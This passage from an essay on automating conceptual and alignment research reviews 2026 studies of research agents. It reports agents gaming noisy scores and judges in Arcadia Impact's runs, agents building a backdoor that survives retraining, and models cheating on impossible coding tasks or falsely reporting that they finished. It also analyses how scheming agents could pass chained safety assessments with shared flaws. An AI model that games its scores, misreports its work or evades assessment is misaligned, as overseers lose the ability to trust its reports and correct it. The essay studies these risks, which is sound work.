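An agent can also abandon an idea for a bad reason. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to have AI agents write four machine-learning papers with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 wrote and ran the code. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper reporting that a plausible way of detecting jailbreaks doesn't work well, and a conference for papers with AI lead authors accepted it.

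One of the failed projects was meant to combine a learned model of an environment with a method of searching through possible futures. Training was slow, and the coding agent ran into time limits after 1% of the planned steps. It then replaced the program with a simpler, standard method that left out the idea the project was supposed to test, although nothing had shown that idea was wrong.

The pipeline also had an agent for revising failed ideas, but it seldom ran because people stopped most failed experiments first. The four attempts are therefore better evidence of drift than of an inability to revise. The sample is small, and coding models have improved a great deal since then.

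In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) found that agents stuck to one approach. They took five conference papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method, and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. One task was to train a model on new material without making it forget the old. In all of the more than 20 runs they examined on this task, the agents combined the same two techniques, under names such as CoSiLoRA and ELoRA. The instructions encouraged agents to search the literature for other ideas, but the agents usually settled early on one approach, often influenced by the code they were working with, and made small changes to it.

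The main agent, running GPT-5, beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs. That success rate is clearly out of date, since Anthropic's agents improved on all ten of their problems in August. But those agents also ended up with similar methods, so the finding of convergence is less dated.

Having other agents criticise the work seems a natural remedy. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes Algorithmist, an agent built this way that runs on GitHub Copilot. Some of its agents write proofs and code, and others review them for errors and novelty. The writing agents then revise and resubmit their work.

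One problem Algorithmist worked on was how to publish the items that appear in many people's data without exposing any one person's. It found a three-item counterexample to a published proof, which invalidated the method that relied on that proof. It also showed that another existing method was close to the best possible of its kind, which gives an explorer a reason to stop improving that method and look elsewhere.

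The instructions for Algorithmist's theory agent are to improve a given paper based on the reviewers' reports, so the agent will normally repair the paper. Algorithmist's success shows that agents can find serious flaws in another agent's work, but it doesn't show whether they would ever decide that the paper addressed the wrong question.

### Ability, prompting or training?

An agent that never revises its ideas may be unable to, may need to be asked, or may have learned in training that revising isn't rewarded. Which explanation is right matters for automation because an instruction is easy to add, while changing a model's training is slow and only its developers can do it.

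Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the agents' failures to the models more than to the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In their statistical analysis, differences in reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and differences in the scaffold for 1.5%. They also started some agents partway through an earlier, successful run. One or two good steps from that run helped on procedural tasks, but on tasks that required hypotheses, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

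But the study compared only two scaffolds, and neither was designed to make an agent revise its beliefs. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that only made plans went from hypotheses to tests to evidence without stating a belief and updating it. When a protocol required it to record its beliefs and link each change to a piece of evidence, it completed the whole cycle from hypothesis to updated belief. *EvoSCM* (2026) had agents write down a model of what causes what and revise it after each experiment. These agents gave more accurate explanations than ordinary agents in three domains. So the agents in the study failed to revise their beliefs at least partly because nobody had asked them to.

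Instructions can't fix every problem, though. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tested agents, including some running GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling agents to keep structured records of their findings, including what would refute them, could not make up for evidence they had overlooked. Summaries that pointed out the patterns in the data helped more. So some of the difficulty is in noticing what matters, which is closer to a lack of ability.

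Training may also contribute, for two reasons. First, researchers rarely publish their dead ends, so models have few examples of someone explaining why an obvious approach fails. Trehan and Chopra quote two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who made this point after working on Erdős's problems with GPT-5 Pro. Second, in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, the Claude agents still received 77% of the available credit without the evidence, because remembering the right answer was enough. Training agents on such a score would reward them for ignoring the data.

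Poor results can also come from poor execution of a good idea. Garikaparthi and colleagues checked this by telling some agents the core idea of the missing method. On the task about forgetting, an agent with the hint reached 78.5% accuracy, below both the best run without a hint (80.4%) and the older methods (86.8%). Knowing the right idea was evidently not enough, so the agents' failures are weaker evidence of poor ideas than they seem.

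There is less evidence on reframing a question, the step exploration needs most. In the study by Sood and colleagues, research students preferred answers from the most structured prompts, which suggests that prompting matters here too. Some of the students' favourite answers reinforced how they already saw the problem, while others reoriented them. Only the second kind helps an explorer change the question. This study also used GPT-OSS-120B, so a current model might do better with the same prompts.

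### Testing agents with a wrong framework

A better test would give agents a subtly wrong framework and count how often they replace it without being told to. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) has come closest to this, using physics. Claude Code agents received measurements from simulated worlds where a familiar law was slightly different. In one, gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2.

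The agents found the true law in 5 of 20 such trials, including four of the five on gravity. In a trial on drag, one agent's analysis favoured an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but the agent reported the familiar value of 1 because it was simpler. Only 23 of the 60 planned trials had started, and just two of the completed ones used unaltered laws, so it isn't yet clear that familiarity caused the failures.

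A conceptual version could start with a framework that defines a part's importance as how much the system's performance falls when someone removes that part. The agent would have to derive rules for deciding which parts are safe to remove. Suppose a building has three generators, any one of which can keep the lights on. Removing one changes nothing, so each generator scores zero, and the framework implies that the owner can remove all three.

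An agent might patch the framework by also checking pairs of parts, but this doesn't help, because removing any two generators still changes nothing. A real replacement would change what "matters" means. For instance, it could average a part's contribution over every possible order of installing the parts. In any order, the first generator installed makes all the difference and the other two make none, so each scores one third. This average is the Shapley value, a standard idea in game theory, so the example is too easy for a real test. The designers would need a flaw that experts agree on but that has no textbook solution.

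Half the agents should get a correct framework, since an agent that replaces every framework has not shown judgement. Some agents in each half should also get a warning that the framework may be wrong. Stronger help than a warning could be modelled on *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026), an environment for testing discovery agents. In one of its conditions, a separate model call checks each result against the competing explanations and discards any explanation that results have contradicted twice.

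Suppose that, without a warning, agents replace the wrong framework in 20 of 100 runs and the correct one in 5. If the warning raises these figures to 70 and 10, the agents can recognise a wrong framework but don't usually look for one. If it raises them to 30 and 15, it has mostly made the agents more willing to replace any framework. Human researchers should do the same task, because people also defend frameworks for too long.

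To test variety as well, the designers should count how many different replacements the agents propose. If a one-line warning is enough to stop the patching, developers can add it to every run, and exploration would lose much of its disadvantage. If agents keep patching after repeated refutations, running more of them will mostly produce more patches, and a person will still have to decide when to start again.

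## Can conceptual work by models be judged?

Counting how often agents replace a wrong framework is of little use unless someone can tell whether the replacement is better. Anyone who knows the Shapley value can check the answer in the example with three generators, but there is no known correct answer for a new definition of agency, so readers have to judge it by the arguments. By late 2026 there was some evidence on how well they do this.

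### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

In 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact gave teams of four to six Claude agents three research tasks and then studied the logs. A run usually lasted about 16 hours, and in that time the agents submitted a couple of hundred findings, each with a hypothesis and a result. The agents could read each other's submissions, and a leaderboard showed how each one scored on a hidden test.

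The researchers also used "check-ins", in which they copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without a competition. A judge model then rated how much the agent was pursuing the researchers' purpose and how much just the score. An agent could lie in a check-in, but Arcadia found the method surprisingly effective.

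One task was to teach a model bundles of made-up associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that, given part of a bundle, it could fill in the rest. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had stayed focused. But the check-ins showed that some had spent part of the run gaming the score, for instance by exploiting its random variation.

The best run came about by accident. The agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, and make it survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, then devised harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and eventually found a backdoor that survived. A repeat with one fewer agent went much the same way. Arcadia thinks the agents could pursue the purpose of the task because they had nothing left to gain from the score.

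This is better evidence that agents can replace a poor measure than either Anthropic study could provide, because those studies kept the score fixed. But the agents didn't change the question, and an experiment could still check their work by testing whether a backdoor survives retraining.

The task closest to conceptual research went badly. The agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were picking up their opinions from Claude, and model judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the judges' scores were noisy, and they mostly exploited the noise instead of looking for evidence. Arcadia told them to try new things, changed the scoring and offered them a person's draft to build on, but each time they went back to trying to raise their scores.

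Three cases are too few to establish that agents are generally good at experiments and bad at essays, and the essay task was unusual in two ways. It fixed the conclusion in advance, which Arcadia thinks may have made gaming more likely. It also rewarded an agent's best score. If the scores for one text have a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 gradings will be almost 1.9 points too high on average, and honest revision might well add less than that. Averaging all the gradings of a text would have removed the incentive to have it graded repeatedly, but it would not have made the judges better at recognising a good essay.

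The researchers' own impressions were too favorable for one run and too harsh for another. They missed the gaming in the run that went well. When they repeated the essay task, they dismissed the whole run, although the check-ins found some real work in it. For example, one agent that restarted without its earlier context began collecting data from a forum. The agents' jargon also became so dense that it was hard to tell what they were doing.

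### Predicting which ideas will work

Experts can find it hard to judge an idea from a description, even when an experiment can later test it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They gave 45 pairs from natural language processing to 25 researchers. Five researchers judged each pair, taking about nine minutes. The majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance.

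On average, the experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. Five people voting by coin toss would agree with theirs 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. So the experts shared little judgement about these ideas, and the judgement they did share didn't help.

Models did no better at first. GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, even with a tool that found and summarised relevant papers. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results, it reached 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs and 64.4% on the 45 that the experts had judged. Wen and colleagues also tried the system on unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for Si's study of human and AI ideas. It got 21 of 33 comparisons right, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

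These models are from early 2025 or before, so current ones may predict much better. But the improvement came from training on recorded outcomes, and GPT-4.1 stayed near chance when it was trained on its own written reasoning instead. Conceptual research has no record of thousands of outcomes to train on.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by grading arguments. For example, people may never agree on the truth of utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. But they can still agree that a puzzle about infinite amounts of well-being is no objection to a version that covers only finite cases.

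One item in their dataset is a mock proof that moral conclusions follow from plain facts. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A bad objection is that the first premise is already a moral claim because it contains an "ought". That premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. A good objection is that the second premise is a moral claim, since it commits us to whatever she believes people ought to do.

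Three experts scored the bad objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall, and scored the good one at least 0.95. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, scored the bad one 0.9.

To measure agreement more widely, the researchers averaged the differences between ratings on several qualities, such as how strong and how clear an objection was. Zero means identical ratings:

| Ratings compared with | Human raters | GPT-5 |
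| --- | --- | --- |
| The main rater's first ratings | 0.139–0.159 | 0.204–0.211 |
| A group's final average, before discussion | 0.081–0.127 | 0.169 |
| A group's final average, after discussion | 0.058–0.069 | – |

The four to six people behind the last two rows rated about 50 objections and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They ended up agreeing closely on the strength of one objection even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. Three large disagreements remained, over what a text meant, how compelling an intuition was, and whether the original argument had already allowed for the objection.

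This is encouraging, but most of the raters worked on the dataset together, and people who discuss ratings for a whole day may converge on a shared mistake. The raters could often tell when a model had written an objection, even though the source was hidden. Some model-written objections made a correct point but then explained it in a way that showed no understanding of it, and raters disagreed about how much credit these deserved.

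### Tests of conceptual reasoning in 2026

An enlarged version of these ratings counts for 60% of the score in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues published in August 2026. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the score on this part is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85.

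A consistency test, which counts for 20%, puts related questions to separate copies of a model. For example, one copy might give a 30% chance that AI systems will be conscious by 2040, while another gives a 40% chance that they will be both conscious and legally recognised as persons by then. These answers contradict each other whether or not AI systems become conscious.

The remaining 20% is a test of decision theory with 407 multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a player may take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the player to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory treats the player's choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the expected value is therefore 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000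 for taking the closed box alone and 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000 for taking both.

Questions about what evidential decision theory recommends therefore have correct answers. Whether anyone should follow the theory is disputed. According to Epoch AI, a separate set of 130 questions covers attitudes on such issues, and these questions don't count towards the index.

An ideal model would score about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91 on the index. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, while even the best models were well below the ceiling on the other two tests. So models were almost perfect when a framework determined the answer and noticeably worse at weighing open-ended arguments, though this may be partly because multiple-choice questions are easier. Scores on the index had also been rising steadily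 since late 2024, so the gap may not last.

Using models to grade other models adds another source of error. In RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, twelve models had to recover parts of moral arguments, such as the premises behind a conclusion. They scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing claims and wrong ones. But the model that graded them agreed only moderately with a human rater, with a kappa of 0.52. If the two would agree half the time by chance, they agreed in 76% of cases. Some of the low scores may therefore be due to the grader's mistakes.

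### Philosophy that people would endorse

A model scored against human experts' ratings loses points for disagreeing with them even if it is right. In ethics, there may be no further fact about who is right. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) considers what people should want from AI in that case.

He describes philosophy partly as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. A philosopher proposes an analysis of a concept, tests it on odd examples, and adjusts either the analysis or the intuitions until they fit. AI systems will have to extend human concepts to cases unlike those in their training, so they will need to do some philosophy even if nobody asks them a philosophical question.

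Carlsmith calls the kind of conceptual work he wants "human-like" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept. Different ways of refining our values could give different answers about, for example, whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. People can still care whether an AI system reflects on such a question in a way they would endorse.

He separates the capability to do this from the disposition to do it. He expects the capability to arrive eventually, because a superintelligent system would know very well how people would extend a concept. Getting the system to reason that way is the harder problem, and he sees it as mostly a version of getting good conceptual research out of a capable AI.

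Carlsmith's most worrying example is manipulation. A very capable system may find ways of influencing people that nobody has thought about, and it would need to recognise which ones humans would count as manipulation. People can't just review each case, because they may not understand what the system is doing, and the influence they are judging might itself have led them to approve.

He doesn't think AI has to get all of philosophy right. Many mistakes do little harm, and nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI system shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. He suggests first building systems that don't go rogue and then using them to work on the subtler questions.

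Philosophy may still be harder to judge than other conceptual research. People can grade a forecaster on short-term predictions, and they can test a method of arguing for safety on systems that would do little harm if the method failed. Ethics has no such practice cases, and although people can see opinion converging, they can't see whether it is converging on the right answer.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic. It points out that work without experiments can go quickly, and that AI could plausibly imitate whatever allows people to know things about philosophy. These are better reasons to expect that AI will be good at philosophy than that people will recognise good philosophy when AI produces it.

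### A conference changes its rules

AI-written work is straining judges in theoretical computer science, even though they have proofs to check and so should have an easier time than philosophers. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) wrote that papers done almost entirely by AI, and comparable to those at major conferences, were becoming more frequent. The public list of 2027 submissions to the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, has 1,665 papers, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. If three of the 99 committee members read each paper, each member would read about 50.

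STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the volume of submissions as one reason for changing the rules. Another is that AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding them, so an author may be unable to answer basic questions about the paper at the conference. For 2027, each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

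Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allows reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC's *Call for Papers* adds that reviewers shouldn't have to work out a paper's central ideas from unclear writing, and that the committee may reject such papers without a full review.

AISTATS 2027, a conference on AI and statistics, gives every submission an AI-generated review aimed at factual correctness, but it forbids reviewers from delegating their judgement to a language model.

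Philosophy journals have a similar problem, but no proofs to check. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, reports that they already receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality. A video rule might suit philosophy even better than computer science, because an author's ability to answer objections is better evidence of a paper's quality when the paper rests entirely on argument. But the rule requires a person who understands the work, so it would not help a laboratory whose agents have produced 200 findings in jargon that nobody there can follow. STOC calls its rules experiments and will not announce its decisions until February 2027.

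### Which style is easier to judge?

Explicit definitions let software find contradictions in framework-driven work, as it did in Gödel's axioms. Such definitions also make the disputes about meaning that divided Cooper's raters less likely. But two consistent theories of manipulation may still differ on whether a particular sales technique is manipulative.

To choose between the two theories, people need to know why someone drew the line where they did. Iterative exploration produces this information along the way. Cooper and colleagues found objections easier to rate when they could see the surrounding debate, and raters often disagreed about whether an author had already taken an objection into account. A record of earlier attempts would usually show whether the author had.

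But the record has to exist, and someone has to be able to read it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. Reading such records also takes a long time. Cooper's raters needed 5 to 15 minutes for a short objection. At 10 minutes each, judging 200 submissions would take 33 hours, about twice as long as Arcadia's agents took to write them.

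An agent's stated reasons may also differ from what drove its choices, which is why Arcadia needed check-ins. If a model tidies up a long record of its work afterwards, a weak idea could look well tested.

*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes an attempt to combine the advantages of both styles. Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, an AI system that stores each argument with its premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion. That claim is also open to objections. Later inquiries can challenge and extend the stored work, and Lean checks the arguments the system has formalised. Pensatura is a working prototype, so it is too early to say whether its records help people judge its conclusions.

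Internal mistakes are probably easier to find in framework-driven work. In exploratory work, it may be easier to judge whether the researcher or agent is asking the right question, but only if they keep an honest record that is short enough to read.

### Grading work with known flaws

Blind grading of work with known flaws could test whether people can judge conceptual work by models. Researchers can often say what was wrong with drafts they abandoned. These drafts would make better test material than essays with planted mistakes, because a competent author once missed the flaws. The test's organisers would collect flawed drafts in both styles, some by people and some by models, and mix them with an equal number of pieces that have survived years of criticism.

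A model would rewrite every piece in the same style to hide who wrote it, as in Si's study of research ideas, and the authors would check that the rewriting hadn't added or removed a flaw. Graders would get the same time for each piece, wouldn't know how many were flawed, and would have to name the flaw to get credit. If they objected to a supposedly sound piece, other experts would check whether they had found a real flaw.

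Half the pieces in each style would come with a record of earlier attempts and why they were dropped, and the other half would not.

Suppose graders catch 70% of the flaws in framework-driven work and 50% in exploratory work. The study would need about 90 flawed pieces in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Adding an equal number of sound pieces brings the total to 360, which would take nine working weeks to grade at an hour each. Testing whether the records help would take more grading.

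If the records closed the gap, laboratories could make exploratory work easier to judge just by having their agents keep better notes. The organisers should also count reasoning errors separately from badly chosen concepts, because graders might catch most of the bad reasoning and still miss most of the bad concepts, in both styles. If so, asking agents for more rigorous frameworks would do little to help people judge their work.

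## What follows for automating alignment research

Overlooking a badly chosen concept can do more harm in alignment research than in philosophy, because developers may rely on the concept when they decide whether an AI system is safe to deploy. So it matters which parts of alignment research AI takes over first, and whether people can still judge the rest.

### What each position expects first

Six kinds of work show the field's range:

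- training models against measured failures, such as sycophancy
- interpretability
- the theory of scalable oversight, meaning methods that use AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone
- agent foundations
- threat models, which describe how an AI system could come to cause harm
- safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy

The four positions on what is easy to automate put this work in different orders:

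| Position | Automated first | Automated last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework-driven work is easier | Theorems in agent foundations and oversight theory; threat models derived from fixed assumptions | Interpretability without a settled theory; safety cases that need a new kind of argument |
| Iterative exploration is easier | Training against measured failures; exploratory interpretability | Long proofs in agent foundations |
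| Checkability decides | Training against measured failures; theorems in both theoretical fields | Threat models; safety cases; the choice of definitions |
| People must supply the concepts | Any work whose question and measure people have already fixed | New threat models; new definitions; deciding what a safety case must show |

AI has already done well at training against measured failures and at proving theorems, which best fits the last two rows. Those rows differ from the first on threat models, which agents can derive in large numbers but people struggle to judge.

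Most of the six mix questions that can be tested by experiment with questions that depend on argument. For example, an agent can propose that some part of a network detects French text, switch that part off and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But whether a full catalogue of such parts would reveal a hidden goal is a matter of argument.

Africa avoided this problem by ranking tasks instead of fields, from the easiest to automate to the hardest:

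1. Specified execution, such as running a set of benchmarks on a new model or building a debate protocol from a written specification. In March 2026, he expected AI to do nearly all of this within 6 to 12 months.
2. Open-ended technical work, such as working out what a circuit in a network represents, designing a new test for sycophancy or proving a new property of a debate protocol.
3. Formalisation, such as defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it, or deciding what a safety case about scheming would have to show. He expected AI to make people perhaps twice as fast at this.
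4. Strategic judgement, such as choosing which threats deserve attention or deciding how far to trust a model when the evidence is mixed.

His ranking depends on how easily people can verify a result, how well they can specify the task, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the work combines. This is close to the checkability view, with some additions. He also splits agent foundations, ranking theorem proving well ahead of choosing the definitions.

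Africa thought that mathematical work might lag behind experiments by 6 to 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, so any lag was short. But Africa saw formalisation as the main bottleneck, and researchers on three of the five agendas he considered said they had not found the right precise questions, which faster proofs don't help much with.

Participants in an online exchange, *What kind of alignment research do you hope to speed up anyway?*, made a similar distinction. One considered AI nowhere near useful for work such as inventing logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Another comment compared AI's help with formalising and proving to robots that do the heavy lifting in a job.

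### Leike's minimum viable product

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 that people needn't solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could aim for a "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest usable version of a product. Here that would be an AI system aligned well enough, and good enough at alignment research, to help align more capable systems.

The following year, Leike and Ilya Sutskever set OpenAI's Superalignment team the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* That team later collapsed, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic.

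Carlsmith argues for this route. Building an aligned human-level researcher should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence without help, they could also build the researcher first and then use its help to build the superintelligence. They might even need that help to succeed. The route also saves time, which matters if AI is speeding up capabilities research while alignment research still depends on a small number of people.

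An early commenter on Leike's proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, agreed that getting alignment research out of early AI systems was extremely important, but saw "tons of ways that delegating alignment can fail" and thought it about equally important for people to do alignment research themselves. The two aims overlap, because people who work hard on alignment also learn how to automate it.

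By January 2026, Leike thought the automated researcher was in sight. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that Claude already produced almost all the research code on Anthropic's alignment team, and that Anthropic's models had been passing the team's interview on research brainstorming since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He also reported an informal poll in which alignment managers would have given up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This implies they thought the tools raised each person's output by about 11% to 33%, which is useful but far from automation. The poll was taken around November 2025, so the figure is probably higher now.

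Leike admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its oversight research concentrated on them for much of 2025. He doesn't think this has to stop the plan, because people have made several areas measurable. They can measure weak-to-strong supervision with PGR, the behaviour of released models with automated audits, and methods of containing a misaligned model with simulated attacks. In other areas, he suggests writing a list of criteria, having agents optimise for it, and revising it until it is hard to game. The agents would then search against a fixed measure, and people would explore by revising it.

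### Carlsmith's two stages

Carlsmith's plan also covers conceptual alignment research. Developers would first automate empirical alignment research, which they can check by experiment. They would then use a great deal of this automated research to improve how people evaluate conceptual research, so that they could automate conceptual work more safely. He doesn't think this is circular, since people can build an AI that does physics without doing much physics themselves.

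The plan relies on two kinds of evaluation, which Carlsmith explains with the example of a murder suspect, Bob. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, which is a judgement about the output. But the detective also assumes that Bob couldn't have invented such a story, which is a judgement about the process behind it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the details would be very weak evidence that the alibi was true.

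Automated researchers could run experiments on both kinds. To test methods for judging output, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory would then try to reach the right answers with the model's help. For philosophy, researchers could write arguments with subtle mistakes, find readers who miss them, and test whether AI assistance lets those readers catch them. For forecasting, they could train a model only on data up to a certain date and score its predictions of later events.

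Researchers would judge the process by studying how training on one kind of task affects a model's behaviour on another. If people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. Good results are some evidence that it will also do well on difficulty 3.

Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, trusts this kind of evidence less. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022 that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Models have since become much better at generalising, as Irving partly grants. His main concern is that nobody has data from systems beyond human level, where behaviour could change sharply.

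The plan also requires conceptual judgements from the start. Someone has to decide whether success with string theory predicts success with threat models, and whether the first automated researchers are safe enough to use. Carlsmith concedes that a safety case for them is partly a conceptual project, because people must combine many kinds of evidence into one accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this without much AI help.

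The plan can still work, since a few careful judgements by people are much easier to arrange than a whole field of conceptual research. But everything later depends on those judgements being right. Africa summarised Carlsmith as hoping that people could verify safety cases through independent lines of evidence. If they can, strategic judgement matters less, but it is hard to know whether the lines of evidence are independent.

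### Errors that survive review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), including Irving, argue that such a plan could fail even if no AI system is scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They imagine a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. People and Agent N study Agent N+1 and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

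Small risks add up along such a chain. If each of ten assessments had an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 18%. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about mistakes that nobody notices. If researchers find no solution, they at least know they have failed.

The argument starts from the difference between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success. People can do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as telling whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes it show one. The problem comes from hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A safety assessment involves at least two tasks of this kind.

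One difficulty is deciding what to infer about alignment from a measurement. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internals and experiments on models deliberately made misaligned. They then have to judge how far the results apply to the system they care about. This is easier for capabilities researchers, because their benchmarks usually measure something close to what they want.

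The other is combining the evidence. Papers often share assumptions, methods and authors, so they can be wrong for the same reasons, and there is no simple rule for how strongly ten of them together support a conclusion.

People make errors on these tasks too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the ether without good evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an agent's errors may be harder to find than a person's:

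- *The errors may be unfamiliar.* An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model under test what the test is for. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not check for it.
- *Training selects for errors that reviewers miss.* If people reward work that looks right to them, the remaining mistakes will be the ones they don't notice.
- *Agents resemble each other.* Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they probably share blind spots.
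- *There is more to read.* Reviewers under pressure have less time for each paper, and a larger body of evidence can hide more complicated connections.
- *People may not be able to follow the argument.* A solution for superintelligence might depend on concepts that no human has.

The second reason is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a body of work has 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They catch 50 of the 100. Developers then train the agents until they no longer make the kinds of error that reviewers caught, which leaves 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones in the next body of work. Reviewers now catch only 9 of 50. The number of missed errors has fallen from 50 to 41, but reviewers who still believe they catch half of all errors will think that only 9 are left.

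Current models make mistakes of the relevant kinds. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. People can currently catch most of these cases fairly easily. The claim that reviewed AI research will contain more hidden errors than reviewed human research remains a prediction, but Arcadia's agents, which learned to exploit noisy judges and wrote in dense jargon, make it more plausible.

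The problem gets worse when agents design the measures as well. People invented PGR, and Anthropic's agents only optimised it. If an agent invents the next measure and that measure has a subtle flaw, every method that other agents develop with it may inherit the flaw.

### Ten studies with one shared flaw

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next agent is not scheming. The papers might all assume the persona selection model, roughly the view that an AI assistant's behaviour comes from a character the underlying model has learned to play. If that view is wrong, all ten could be misleading at once.

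Suppose that, if the agent is scheming, each of the ten studies has a 10% chance of misleading people into thinking the agent is safe. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten mislead people is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the studies share a flaw that makes all of them mislead. Each study can still have a 10% chance of misleading, about half of it from the shared flaw, so a reader who examines any single study would see no difference. But the chance that all ten mislead is now about 5%, or 500 million times higher.

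To see what this does to an overall assessment, assume that people initially think the agent has a 20% chance of scheming, and that a study never raises a false alarm. After nothing but reassuring results, the chances are:

| Evidence | Chance that all the studies mislead, if the agent is scheming | Remaining chance that the agent is scheming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten independent studies | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 40 billion |
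| Ten studies with a possible shared flaw | 5% | 1.2% |
| A hundred studies with the same possible flaw | 5% | 1.2% |
| Ten studies with the possible flaw, and one that doesn't depend on it | 0.5% | 0.12% |

After ten studies that share an assumption, ninety more of the same kind add practically nothing, while a single study on a different basis reduces the risk tenfold. Automation makes the ninety very easy to produce, but finding a different basis is conceptual work, and someone must also notice the shared assumption.

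Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but others don't show up even if people compare every pair of papers. The same thing happens with the two fair coins from earlier, where the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two determine the third.

The connections can also change suddenly. Many papers may assume that a model can't deliberately influence its own training. If the next agent learns to do that, all of those papers become unreliable at once.

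An agent could select a few key papers so that people have less to combine. But people would then have to trust its judgement about which papers matter, and that judgement is also hard to supervise.

### Why iteration may not correct the mistake

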